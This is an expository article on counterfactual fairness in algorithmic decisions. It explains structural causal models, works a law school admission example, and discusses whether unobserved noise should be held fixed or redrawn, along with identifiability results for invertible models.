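# Deterministic and non-deterministic latent causes in counterfactual fairness

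## What counterfactual fairness asks and what a causal model must supply

A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had some protected attribute of theirs, such as race or sex, been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced this criterion with insurance, lending, hiring and predictive policing in mind, where a predictor trained on past decisions may carry past discrimination forward. People choose the protected attribute beforehand, as a value judgement.

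Suppose a school has rejected an applicant. An auditor checking for counterfactual fairness asks whether the school would have rejected the same applicant if their protected attribute, A, had been different. The school's records contain only the decision made under the applicant's actual A.

Checking whether the predictor uses A is not enough either. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer therefore charges that group more without using race. To see what is wrong with the price, one has to know that aggressiveness affects both car colour and accidents, while race affects only car colour.

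### What the model contains

The usual framework for this is the structural causal model, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has a set V of observed variables, a set U of background variables, which nothing in the model causes, and a set F of functions called structural equations. Each function gives the value of one observed variable from its direct causes. Unlike an algebraic equation, a structural equation has a direction, with the effect on the left. The model also includes a probability distribution over U, which describes how people vary.

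A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Kusner and colleagues assume that the graph has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The descendants of A are the variables one can reach from A along the arrows. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that the assumptions lie in the arrows an analyst leaves out. For example, omitting the arrow from sex to choice of university department assumes that sex has no direct influence on that choice, while including it allows for an influence that may turn out to be zero.

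A full assignment of values to the background variables, U = u, represents one person at one moment, called a unit in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018). Given u, the equations determine the values of all the model's other variables for that person.

An intervention that sets A to 0 replaces the equation for A with A = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes this as a minimal modification that makes the hypothetical condition true. Intervening is different from selecting the people who already have A = 0. Loftus and colleagues show the difference with a model in which a third variable Z influences both A and an outcome Y. People with different values of A then tend to have different values of Z, and their outcomes differ partly because of Z. Intervening on A removes Z's influence on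 A, so the resulting difference in Y comes only from A.

Some statisticians doubt that it makes sense to speak of intervening on race or sex. Kusner and colleagues reply that such an intervention is shorthand for many narrower ones, each perhaps feasible alone even if nobody could carry out all of them together. Experimenters already perform one when they randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. The reply seems reasonable, but auditors should state which of these narrower interventions the A in their model stands for.

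### Three steps from evidence to counterfactual

To forecast the effect of an intervention on people in general, an analyst needs only the changed equations and the distribution of U. To answer a question about a particular person, the analyst must also use what happened to that person as evidence about U. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, give the example of a driver who took a surface street instead of the freeway and took an hour to get home. The slow trip gives the driver information about that night's traffic, which changes the driver's estimate of how long the freeway would have taken.

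The computation that makes use of such evidence has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background variables U from what was observed about the person.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with its hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: solve the changed equations, using the U from the first step.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate this with a student named Joe. Their model relates a student's time in a remedial programme T, amount of homework H and exam score S, all measured in standard deviations from the mean (the letters here differ from theirs). The equations are H = 0.5T + U_H and S = 0.7T + 0.4H + U_S. Joe has T = 0.5, H = 1 and S = 1.5, and they ask what he would have scored with twice the homework.

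Abduction gives U_H = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and U_S = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. The action step replaces the homework equation with H = 2. Prediction then gives S = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9, so doubling the homework would have raised Joe's score from 1.5 to 1.9.

That answer depends on keeping U_S at 0.75 in the hypothetical world. U_S covers everything that affects Joe's exam result apart from the programme and the homework, which presumably includes lasting traits like ability as well as sleep and luck with the questions. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explicitly assume that the background variables do not change under the hypothetical intervention. This assumption looks harmless in Joe's case, but it can determine the conclusion of a fairness audit.

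Joe's three measurements also determine the background variables exactly. With fewer measurements, many values of U would fit the evidence, and abduction would yield the posterior distribution of U given the evidence. The prediction step would then return a distribution of outcomes instead of the single number it returned for Joe.

### The definition and its first lemma

Write X for the observed features other than A, Ŷ for the predictor's output, and Ŷ(a, U) for the output after an intervention that sets A to a. (The 2017 paper puts the intervention in a subscript; this lighter notation is that of Loftus and colleagues.) Kusner and colleagues define a predictor as counterfactually fair if, for every context X = x and A = a,

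P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every value a′ that A can take.

For a person with features x and attribute a, we infer the background variables from those facts, then compute the distribution of predictions twice, once with A left as it was and once with A changed to a′. Counterfactual fairness requires the two distributions to be the same. Both sides of the equation condition on the same facts, including A = a, because both concern the same person. They differ only in the value to which the intervention sets A.

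The capital U deliberately marks a random variable, so the definition compares two distributions and does not require the two predictions to agree for each possible u. Plečko and Bareinboim objected that this falls short of a truly individual notion of fairness. Silva (2024), a co-author of the 2017 paper, argues in reply in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the weaker and stronger requirements differ only in essentially useless cases, such as a predictor that makes a separate random draw in each world. For a school that admits on the recorded score, with no lottery, the distinction matters little. Setting A to the value it already has changes nothing, so the left side puts probability one on the decision the applicant actually received, and the right side must then do the same.

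The definition does not require accuracy. As Silva notes, a school could toss a coin for every applicant and be counterfactually fair. The definition also does not specify how an auditor should apply it to a whole dataset. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes one current practice, which is to generate a counterfactual version of each person and count how many decisions change.

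The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to make the predictor a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper shows that any such predictor is counterfactually fair. To see why, let W be a non-descendant of A. Abduction gives the same result on both sides of the definition because the evidence is the same. The action step changes only the equation for A, and W does not depend on A or anything downstream of A. The prediction step therefore returns the same distribution for W whether the analyst sets A to a or to a′, and the same holds for any function of such variables.

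Background variables have no causes in the model, so they are never descendants of A, and a predictor that uses only them is fair by the lemma. The converse does not hold, because a predictor that uses a descendant of A can also be fair if A's influence cancels out. For instance, if X = A + U, the predictor X − A uses both A and its descendant X, but it equals U and is therefore fair. These results depend on the assumed graph. If an analyst wrongly omits an arrow from A to W, the proof still holds for the model, but the predictor may be unfair in the world.

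### Same features, different people

Counterfactual fairness compares predictions for the same person under different values of A, which requires a causal model. Comparing two people with the same features but different values of A needs no causal model, but it is a different test. Kusner and colleagues show the difference with the equation X = A + U, where two people with the same X but different values of A must also differ in U. The counterfactual comparison holds U fixed, so changing A also changes X.

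Suppose the predictor is Ŷ = λU, where λ ≠ 0. It depends only on a background variable, so it is counterfactually fair by Lemma 1. Among people with the same feature value x, those with A = a must have U = x − a, and those with A = a′ must have U = x − a′. Their predictions therefore differ by λ(a′ − a), which is not zero. (The paper mistakenly prints this difference with the opposite sign, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) Matching on x makes this fair predictor look unfair because it compares people with different values of U. For any one person, changing A would have changed X but not U, so the prediction would have stayed the same.

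A counterfactually unfair predictor can also pass the comparison. The predictor Ŷ = λX passes because it gives matched people identical outputs. But X contains A, so changing A from a to a′ would shift every person's prediction by λ(a′ − a). The insurer's prediction in the red car example is unfair for the same reason.

Comparing whole groups can hide even more. Loftus and colleagues construct a case in which the background variable is in effect a fair coin. A is either 0 or 1, and the prediction equals A for people whose coin shows heads and 1 − A for people whose coin shows tails. Changing A would flip each person's prediction, but half of the people would get a positive prediction whichever value everyone was assigned, so a randomised experiment would find no average effect of A. If the coin is independent of A, this predictor also satisfies demographic parity, the condition that the distribution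 of predictions is the same in every group.

### An applicant with a score of 72

Kusner and colleagues tried out their criterion on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. In one of their models, entrance-test scores and grades depend on race, on sex and on a latent variable (an unobserved cause of the observed features) that they call knowledge. A stripped-down, invented version of that model has a single test score X and a single protected attribute A, which is either 0 or 1:

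X = 70 + 5K − 4A + 5e

K is the applicant's knowledge. The last term, e, is noise, which covers everything else that affected the score, such as a bad night's sleep or lucky guesses. K and e are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and A affects neither of them. An increase of one standard deviation in either K or e therefore raises the score by five points. Having A = 1 lowers the score by four points at any level of knowledge.

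The school admits everyone who scores 74 or more. Scores average 70 in the group with A = 0 and 66 in the group with A = 1, with a standard deviation of about 7.1 in both, so the school admits roughly 29 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second.

The school rejects the applicant, who has A = 1 and X = 72, and would also reject an applicant with A = 0 and the same score. The two applicants differ in K + e, even though rejecting both may look even-handed. The equation gives K + e = (72 − 66)/5 = 1.2 for the first and K + e = (72 − 70)/5 = 0.4 for the second. The applicant with A = 1 had more knowledge, better luck, or both, but the four-point penalty made their scores equal.

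Lemma 1 does not apply to the school's rule, because the rule uses X, a descendant of A. The auditor therefore has to run the three steps. The action step sets A to 0, so the equation becomes X = 70 + 5K + 5e. The prediction step needs K and e, but abduction has supplied only their sum. An applicant with K = 1.2 and e = 0 is well prepared and had an ordinary day, while one with K = 0 and e = 1.2 has average knowledge and had a good day. Both score 72, and infinitely many other combinations of K and e give the same score.

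If e is a background variable like Joe's U_S, the applicant keeps its value in the hypothetical world, including the effect of a good day. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) instead keeps the latent variable and redraws the features under the changed attribute, because it treats noise as external disturbance, like a distracting neighbour during homework. Kusner and colleagues allow either reading, since the weaker of their assumptions about latent variables let a probability distribution replace a structural equation. Experiments cannot decide between the two readings. Silva compares a model X = A + e, in which one noise term serves for every value of A, with a model in which each value of A has its own noise term. No experiment can distinguish these models, but the choice between them affects whether a predictor is counterfactually fair.

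The applicant's knowledge, K, stays the same only because the model has no arrow from A to K. An auditor who believes that the protected attribute shaped the applicant's schooling might want to add one. Before anyone can say whether this applicant would have reached 74, the auditor has to decide what happens to both K and e when A changes from 1 to 0.

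## Deciding which unobserved variables to hold fixed and which to treat as chance

An auditor can sometimes avoid that decision. Kusner and colleagues describe three increasingly strong levels of causal assumptions for building a counterfactually fair predictor, and the weakest involves no latent variables.

At Level 1 the predictor uses only observed features that A does not affect. Lemma 1 then guarantees fairness, and the analyst needs to know only which features come after A in the causal order. But race and sex come so early in life that they affect almost all recorded features. The school in the example records only a test score, which A lowers, so at Level 1 it would have nothing to base admissions on.

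At Level 2, the analyst postulates latent variables that are non-deterministic causes of the features, meaning they set a feature's probability distribution but not its value. For example, among applicants with K = 1.2 and A = 1, scores would spread around 72 with a standard deviation of five points. The predictor uses the information the features provide about K, in the form of a posterior distribution.

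At Level 3 the model is fully deterministic. Kusner and colleagues suggest making each feature a function of its causes plus an error term, then calculating each person's error term from their record. The applicant's group averages 66, so a score of 72 gives an error of six points. Those six points equal 5(K + e), a mix of knowledge and luck, but the predictor can use all of them without anyone separating the two. Level 3 therefore gets the most information from the features.

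### What "deterministic" can mean

Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 tends to settle three questions at once:

1. Do a feature's causes fix its value?
2. Can one work out the latent variable exactly from the features and A?
3. Would the person have had the same noise if A had been different?

An analyst can write a feature as a function of its causes without deciding whether to hold the unobserved causes fixed. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014) shows how little such a function assumes, using the example of how long a headache lasts with and without aspirin, measured on a logarithmic scale. One can describe the duration with two probability distributions, one for each choice. The equation duration = average for that choice + E, where E is the deviation from that average, produces the same two distributions. An analyst can use the equation to work out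 how long a particular headache would have lasted under the other choice only if E would have had the same value under either choice, and the two distributions do not include that assumption.

Dawid then gives each choice its own error term, with a correlation ρ between them. For the test score, this means replacing e with e₀, the applicant's luck if A = 0, and e₁, their luck if A = 1:

- X = 70 + 5K + 5e₀ if A = 0
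- X = 66 + 5K + 5e₁ if A = 1

If ρ = 1, the applicant has the same luck in both worlds, which is replayed noise. If ρ = 0, the luck they had gives no information about the luck they would have had, so the auditor can draw it afresh. Each group's scores have the same distribution whatever ρ is, so no experiment can distinguish the two models that Silva compared. In every case the score is fully determined by A, K, e₀ and e₁, so a model can be deterministic in form and still treat luck as a fresh draw.

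Whether one can recover a latent variable depends on what the school has measured and how the causes combine. Kusner and colleagues sketch a model in which a person gets a job if they are qualified and either the employer is unprejudiced or the person is outside the disfavoured group. These causes fully determine the outcome, but when a member of the disfavoured group has no job, one cannot tell from the record whether the person was unqualified, the employer was prejudiced, or both.

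Combining the first two questions gives four cases:

| | Latent variable recoverable | Latent variable not recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Causes fix the feature | Score = group average + error. Subtracting the group average gives the error. | Qualifications, employer prejudice and A fix who gets a job, but a jobless person's record does not reveal the reason. |
| Causes leave the feature partly random | Coursework reveals a student's ability exactly but still varies by chance, as in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. | Law students' grades and test scores vary randomly around a level that depends on knowledge, race and sex, as in the Level 2 model of Kusner and colleagues. |

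The lower left case is possible, although noise usually hides the latent variable. Suppose knowledge came in levels worth ten points each, and luck moved a score by less than five points either way. An auditor could work out the level exactly from the score and the applicant's A, though luck would still determine where within a ten-point band the score fell. The auditor could then find the luck by subtraction, but would still have to decide whether the applicant keeps it when A changes.

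*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* assumes this case, in which a known function of a student's features and sensitive attribute returns the student's ability with probability one, even though the features are noisy. It justifies the assumption on the grounds that homework and class participation provide substantial information about ability. But substantial information is much less than exact recovery, and no such function exists for a single score like the applicant's when luck is normally distributed.

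### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues built both a Level 2 and a Level 3 model of the law students mentioned earlier. The Law School Admission Council's survey recorded each student's race, sex, entrance-test score (LSAT), grade-point average from before law school (GPA) and first-year average at law school (FYA). The researchers ruled out Level 1 because they believed that race and sex influenced all three marks. They trained predictors of FYA on 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest.

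The Level 2 model has a latent variable K, for knowledge. With R for race, S for sex and the weights renamed for brevity, its equations are:

- GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))
- FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)
- K ~ Normal(0, 1)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution". A Poisson distribution covers the whole numbers from zero up, and the expression in its brackets is its mean. K is unobserved, so Kusner and colleagues estimated its posterior distribution from the training data using Stan, a programming language for statistical inference. They called the predictor they built on K "Fair K".

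The Level 3 model has no knowledge variable. Each mark is a baseline plus effects of race and sex plus an error:

- GPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + ε₁
- LSAT = b₂ + r₂R + s₂S + ε₂
- FYA = b₃ + r₃R + s₃S + ε₃

The errors are independent of race and sex but may be correlated with one another. To estimate them, Kusner and colleagues predicted GPA from race and sex alone and subtracted the prediction from each student's actual GPA, then did the same for LSAT. A student who scored three points higher on the LSAT than predicted has an LSAT residual of three. "Fair Add" uses the two residuals to predict FYA.

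They compared these with two ordinary predictors. The error is the root mean squared error on the test students, so lower is better:

| Predictor | Inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | GPA and LSAT residuals | 0.918 |

(The paper describes all four as logistic regressions, which is odd for a continuous grade.)

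Fair Add's error is about 5 percent higher than Full's, and Fair K's is about 6 percent higher. On these data, removing the modelled influence of race and sex reduced accuracy only slightly. Kusner and colleagues attribute Fair Add's advantage over Fair K to its stronger assumptions. This is plausible because two residuals keep more of a student's record than a single estimate of knowledge does. But Fair Add's error is only 0.011 lower than Fair K's, and the paper reports no margin of error.

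The comparison does not show that the Level 3 model is closer to the truth. It measures error against first-year grades that Kusner and colleagues consider biased, so a predictor gains accuracy by reproducing the bias. The two models also differ in how race affects LSAT scores, not only in randomness. In the Level 2 model, race multiplies a student's expected score by a factor, while in the Level 3 model it adds or subtracts the same number of points for everyone in a group. A Level 2 race weight of −0.1 would lower an expected score of 40 by 3.8 points and one of 30 by 2.9. Fair Add subtracts a group average, which cannot undo an effect that varies with a student's knowledge, so it may not be fair if the Level 2 model is true.

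Kusner and colleagues then tested whether Full and Unaware were counterfactually fair. They assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the survey and generated artificial student records from it, once with the students' actual race and sex and once with one of these changed. They fitted each predictor to both sets of records and plotted the two distributions of predicted FYA, which should coincide if the predictor is fair. Full's curves separated for every change of race but not for a change of sex, and Unaware showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Sex made little difference because the fitted weights for men and women were nearly equal, at 0.93 and 1.06 on GPA and 1.1 for both on LSAT.

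These plots show what the Level 2 model implies about the two predictors. They cannot test the model, because it generated both sets of records. The procedure drew new noise for each set, so the plots do not show what would happen if each student's noise stayed the same. Matching curves would not have proved fairness, since changes in individual students' predictions could cancel out, as in the coin example of Loftus and colleagues.

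Kusner and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method was bound to do well on a model that obeys its assumptions. They reply that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data, to see how the methods behave with limited samples when the assumptions hold. That is a reasonable defence of a new method, but someone auditing a real school must also justify the assumptions. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are in general impossible to refute, even with experimental data on every variable, and advise treating them as provisional conjectures.

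### The case for holding everything fixed

A rejected applicant is asking about their own application, including the luck that affected it. Suppose the applicant who scored 72 has average knowledge (K = 0) and had a good day (e = 1.2). If the auditor sets A to 0 and redraws the luck, the new score averages 70, two points below the actual one. The score drops because setting A to 0 removes a four-point penalty, but redrawing the luck removes, on average, the six points the applicant gained from it.

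Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, holds fixed every condition that might affect a person's response, whether it arises before or after the treatment. These conditions make up the background variables u. In this view, u fully determines the response, and probabilities only express our ignorance of u. When cause and effect each have two values, every u must produce one of four patterns. In the example, the school would admit the applicant whatever their A, reject them whatever their A, admit them only with A = 1, or admit them only with A = 0, which is the applicant's complaint.

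As the coin example showed, an average effect cannot settle such a complaint. The same problem arises in medicine. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug that leaves the death rate at 10 percent, either because it affects no one or because it saves a tenth of the patients and kills another tenth.

Mueller and Pearl also show that it is sometimes possible to work out from data how many people a treatment helps and harms. In another invented example, a trial finds that 49 percent of men survive with a drug and 21 percent without it. A survey of men who chose whether to take the drug finds that 70 percent survive. If only 21 percent would have survived without the drug, it must save at least 49 percent (70 minus 21). It cannot save more, because only 49 percent survive when everyone takes it, so it saves exactly 49 percent. Since it raises survival by only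 28 percentage points, it must also kill 21 percent.

The argument assumes that each man would respond to the drug the same way in a trial as in ordinary life. It also requires both a trial and a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, because their choices carry information about hidden factors. It is therefore hard to apply to a fairness audit, since nobody can assign applicants a race at random and applicants do not choose one.

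### The case for chance, and the dispute between Dawid and Pearl

Noise may be a passing disturbance that has little to do with the applicant, like the distracting neighbour mentioned earlier. It may also be implausible that the same disturbance would have occurred if the applicant had lived since birth with a different A. They would probably not have sat beside the same neighbour or guessed the same answers.

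Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, object to individual counterfactuals more generally. They were responding to Pearl and others, whose approach to treatment decisions they call "dangerously misguided". In a passage quoted in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024), they criticize the notion that a patient has one definite response to each possible treatment, including treatments the patient never receives. They argue that this makes sense only if the present state of the universe fully determines its future. Even then, they add, conditions that arise after the treatment are hard to allow for, and with limited information we can predict only probabilities.

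Pearl had answered much of this in 2000, in reply to an earlier paper by Dawid. He argued that conditions that arise after the treatment are already part of u. On testability, he compared counterfactuals to physical laws. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been with a different current, and nobody rejects the law because one cannot pass both currents at once. He also argued that if a counterfactual conclusion has practical consequences, those consequences test its assumptions, and if it has none, a mistaken assumption does no harm.

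In Pearl's example of such a test, someone takes aspirin and their headache goes away. Saying that the aspirin cured it amounts to predicting that people whom aspirin has helped once will benefit from it again more often than average. Researchers can check this over repeated headaches, provided people's characteristics stay the same.

Pearl's reply works for lasting traits. If the applicant took the test several more times, their average score would give a good idea of their knowledge, K, but the luck of the first sitting, e, would not recur. The dilemma is also less convincing in a fairness audit. The auditor's finding may have a practical consequence, such as the school admitting the applicant, but nobody will ever see the score the applicant would have had with A = 0. Pearl's reply therefore gives good reason to hold K fixed but much less reason to hold e fixed.

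Dawid instead proposes choosing between options by comparing the probability distribution of results under each. That suits a school designing a rule for future applicants. For questions about what caused a past result, such as who is to blame in a legal case, Dawid accepts that some form of counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable, but warns that people underestimate how hard it is to model. A complaint about a past rejection raises this kind of question, so an auditor could accept most of Dawid's criticism and still need individual counterfactuals.

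The argument has continued in medicine, where it is partly about values. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, point out that when the outcome is death, the optimal policy under the counterfactual approach will generally let more people die than a policy based only on the results of each treatment. Mueller and Pearl responded that a counterfactual approach is vital for effective policies. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that the two approaches lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that decision makers can care about counterfactual results without being inconsistent, and maintains that statisticians should not dictate what they care about. This answers the charge that caring about counterfactual results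 is incoherent, but an applicant's counterfactual score is still just as hard to find out.

Beckers tries to find a compromise between the two sides. Even in a deterministic world, the few variables in a model may not determine each result through a stable function, so Beckers lets a structural equation permit several values. A variable keeps its actual value as long as its causes keep theirs. If a cause changes, the variable can take any value the equation permits. The applicant's score is therefore still 72 if A stays at 1, but it could be any of a range of scores if A changes to 0. This avoids claiming that there is one true counterfactual score, but it still doesn't hold the applicant's good day fixed when A changes.

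### Questions for a domain expert

An auditor can treat different sources of noise differently. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, recommends deciding which arrows belong in a causal graph by asking about the sources of variation in each variable. For the score, a teacher or test designer might list knowledge, nerves, sleep, lucky guesses, a noisy room and a harsh marker. The auditor can then ask the following about each source.

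1. Would it recur if the applicant took the test again? Knowledge would, and lucky guesses would not. Data from repeat sittings can help here. In the example, K accounts for half of the variance within each group, so two sittings with fresh luck would have a correlation of 0.5. Nerves are harder to classify. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* counts the handling of stress as randomness, yet some people are nervous at every test.

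2. Had it already happened when A made its difference? If A stands for the name a marker sees on the paper, the applicant's sleep and guesses came earlier, which is a good reason to hold them fixed. If A stands for a characteristic the applicant has had since birth, everything about the test day came later and might have gone differently.

3. Does A affect it? If applicants with A = 1 more often sit the test in noisy rooms, then the noisy room is a descendant of A, and the graph needs an arrow to it.

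4. Would it have changed the score by the same amount? A correct guess may be worth one mark to anybody, but a harsh marker might take more marks from applicants with A = 1. In that case a single term 5e for both groups is wrong.

5. Can anyone measure it? A second marker could reveal how harsh the first one was, and the test centre may have a record of disturbances. Once the auditor has measured an influence, it no longer has to be part of the noise.

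6. Does the latent variable deserve its name? In a second case study, of 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, Kusner and colleagues inferred a latent factor that they called "criminality" from whether officers had arrested, frisked, searched or used force on a man, and whether they had found a weapon. They do not claim a solid theoretical basis for it. Such a factor could easily reflect the habits of the officers as well as the conduct of the men.

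7. Should the applicant keep the benefit of it? An expert can explain how a good day raises a score, but whether the applicant has a claim to those points depends on what the school wants the test to do. In a contest for the best score on the day they would count, while in a test meant to measure knowledge they would not.

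## Computing counterfactuals when everything unobserved is held fixed

An auditor who decides that the applicant should keep everything unobserved, luck included, needs only the average score in each group. Each of the three steps is then one line of arithmetic:

1. Abduction: subtract the average of the applicant's own group from their score. The residual is 72 − 66 = 6.
2. Action: set A to 0, which raises the average to 70.
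3. Prediction: add the residual to the new average. The counterfactual score is 70 + 6 = 76.

The school admits applicants who score at least 74, so it would have admitted this applicant if A had been 0. Under this model, the school's rule is not counterfactually fair. The decision would change in the same way for everyone with A = 1 who scored at least 70 but less than 74, about 16 percent of that group.

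The auditor doesn't need to know how much of the six points was luck, because the equation for A = 0 adds the same 5(K + e) to a different average. The auditor can therefore combine K and e into a single error term, ε = 5(K + e), and write X = 70 − 4A + ε.

### When one record gives one answer

The answer is a single number because only one value of ε fits a score of 72 with A = 1. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, call such an equation bijective. With the feature's other causes fixed, each noise value produces a different feature value, and every feature value comes from some noise value. The auditor can therefore solve the equation for the noise.

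Suppose instead that the noise is nervousness, and that a moderate amount raises the score while too little or too much lowers it. A mediocre score could then come from a very calm applicant or a very anxious one, and these two might have scored differently with A = 0. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) gives an equation of this kind, in which two noise values produce the same observation but different counterfactuals.

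Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues list three common kinds of equation that are bijective. Here m, s and h are functions that the analyst estimates or assumes:

| Model | Equation | What changing A does |
|---|---|---|
| Additive error | X = m(A) + ε | Moves everyone by the same number of points |
| Location-scale | X = m(A) + s(A)ε, with s(A) > 0 | Also stretches or shrinks everyone's distance from the average |
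| Post-nonlinear | X = h(m(A) + ε), with h invertible | Moves everyone by the same amount on another scale, such as the logarithm of the score |

The choice of model can change an audit's result. Suppose scores had a standard deviation of 10 in the applicant's group and 5 in the other. The applicant's score of 72 would be 0.6 standard deviations above their group's average of 66, so the location-scale model would give a counterfactual score of 70 + 0.6 × 5 = 73, and the school would still reject the applicant. The additive model would still give 76.

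### Keeping a person's rank

In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) avoid choosing an equation by assuming that people keep their rank. For example, they assume that a woman with more education than 60 percent of women would have had more education than 60 percent of men if she had been a man. The applicant outscored about 80 percent of their own group, and the score with the same rank in the other group is 76. This agrees with the additive model because the two groups' scores have the same shape and spread. If the standard deviations were 10 and 5, matching ranks would give 73, as the location-scale model does.

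If one feature affects another, the analyst has to convert them in causal order. In an example about loans, Plečko and Meinshausen assume that sex affects education and that both affect salary. They first replace a woman's education with the education that has the same rank among men. Then they find the rank of her salary among women with her actual education, and give her the salary with that rank among men with her converted education.

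They also applied the method to records of people on parole, with white people as the baseline group. It changed one non-white man's count of prior offences from 17 to 13, and another's from 20 to 11. The changed counts depend on an assumption that Plečko and Meinshausen say nobody can test, even in principle, so they shouldn't be read as findings about the two men.

They give several reasons for the assumption. Matching ranks changes the data as little as possible and keeps people in their original order. Part of what a model treats as noise may be upbringing or genes, which could stay the same if the person's sex were different. They also doubt it could be fair for very successful people to lose their rank. Only the point about upbringing and genes gives a reason to think the counterfactual is true, and it applies better to knowledge than to lucky guesses.

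The argument for ranks is stronger if the auditor accepts two conditions. The noise must be independent of A, and increasing it must raise the feature for every value of A. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues include a theorem that, under these conditions, the data determine the counterfactuals. Any two models that meet both conditions and fit the data perfectly therefore give the same counterfactuals, whether they use equations, ranks or neural networks.

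Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give an example in which the second condition fails and two models produce the same data but imply different counterfactuals. In both models, U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Y = U for treated people. For untreated people, one model has Y = U − 1 and the other has Y = −U. If an untreated person has Y = −0.2, the first model implies that treatment would have given Y = 0.8, and the second implies that it would have given Y = 0.2.

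The same reversal in the school's model would give the applicant a counterfactual score of 70 − 6 = 64. This is implausible for knowledge, since it would mean that knowing more lowers the scores of people with A = 0. A reversal is more plausible for some other traits. If interviewers reward assertiveness in men and punish it in women, an assertive woman with a low mark might have had a high mark as a man, but matching ranks would give her a low counterfactual mark.

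### Learned invertible models

For complicated features such as images, researchers train neural networks to run in both directions, from noise to data and back. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses invertible mechanisms to alter chest X-rays. From the X-ray of a 52-year-old white man, for example, it generates versions in which the patient is Black, female or 22 years old, and it uses such images to test other models. The calculation is the same as for the applicant, but on a larger scale. The mechanism is run backwards with the actual attributes, then forwards with the changed ones.

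*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), which aims to make prediction sets counterfactually fair, also assumes that the features are invertible in the noise once A is known. It acknowledges that this assumption may seem strong but says that work on fairness often makes it. But invertibility is not enough, because both models in the treatment example are invertible.

*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) shows that a network can compute correct counterfactuals without recovering the true noise, provided its relabelling of the noise preserves the noise distribution and the mechanisms. For instance, measuring luck in different units leaves the counterfactuals unchanged, but reversing its scale in one group changes them. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, prove that invertibility and a relabelling that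 is the same in every context are enough to determine all counterfactuals, even if the noise pushes a feature up in one context and down in another. In simulations where the direction of this effect switched abruptly, their network had a mean squared counterfactual error of 0.16, against about 0.73 for three other methods. The auditor still has to use knowledge of the feature to justify assuming that the relabelling is consistent, because a model with the noise reversed in one group can fit the data just as well.

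Counterfactuals are even harder to determine from data when the noise has several dimensions. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman take two independent normal noise variables and rotate the pair, like a point on a graph, for some values of the causes but not others. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of the data, but it generally changes the counterfactuals. Images need many noise variables, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the altered X-rays are correct.

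Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a practical check. After training one model, the analyst trains a second to fit the data equally well while making its counterfactuals differ as much as possible from the first model's. In an example with one-dimensional noise, any difference immediately worsened the fit. In an example with two-dimensional noise, the second model kept fitting well until the difference was about as large as the typical change from the intervention. Such a difference is a useful warning, but the check covers only the kinds of model the analyst allows. If both models have a single noise term and an outcome that always increases with it, their counterfactuals will match even if the real process is more complicated.

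### Features with two or more categories

A deterministic model can also give a probability. Suppose the school records whether each applicant took an advanced course, and for the moment let X = 1 mean that they did. Each applicant has a fixed number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and X = 1 when U is below a threshold p, which is 0.7 for applicants with A = 0 and 0.5 for those with A = 1.

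Someone with A = 1 who did not take the course must have a U between 0.5 and 1. With A = 0, they would have taken it if their U was below 0.7. The interval from 0.5 to 0.7 covers 0.2 of that 0.5 range, so the probability is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This probability reflects only the auditor's ignorance of U. Out of 100 such people, about 40 would have taken the course, but the auditor cannot tell from their records which 40. Someone with A = 1 who did take the course has a U below 0.5 and would certainly have taken it with A = 0.

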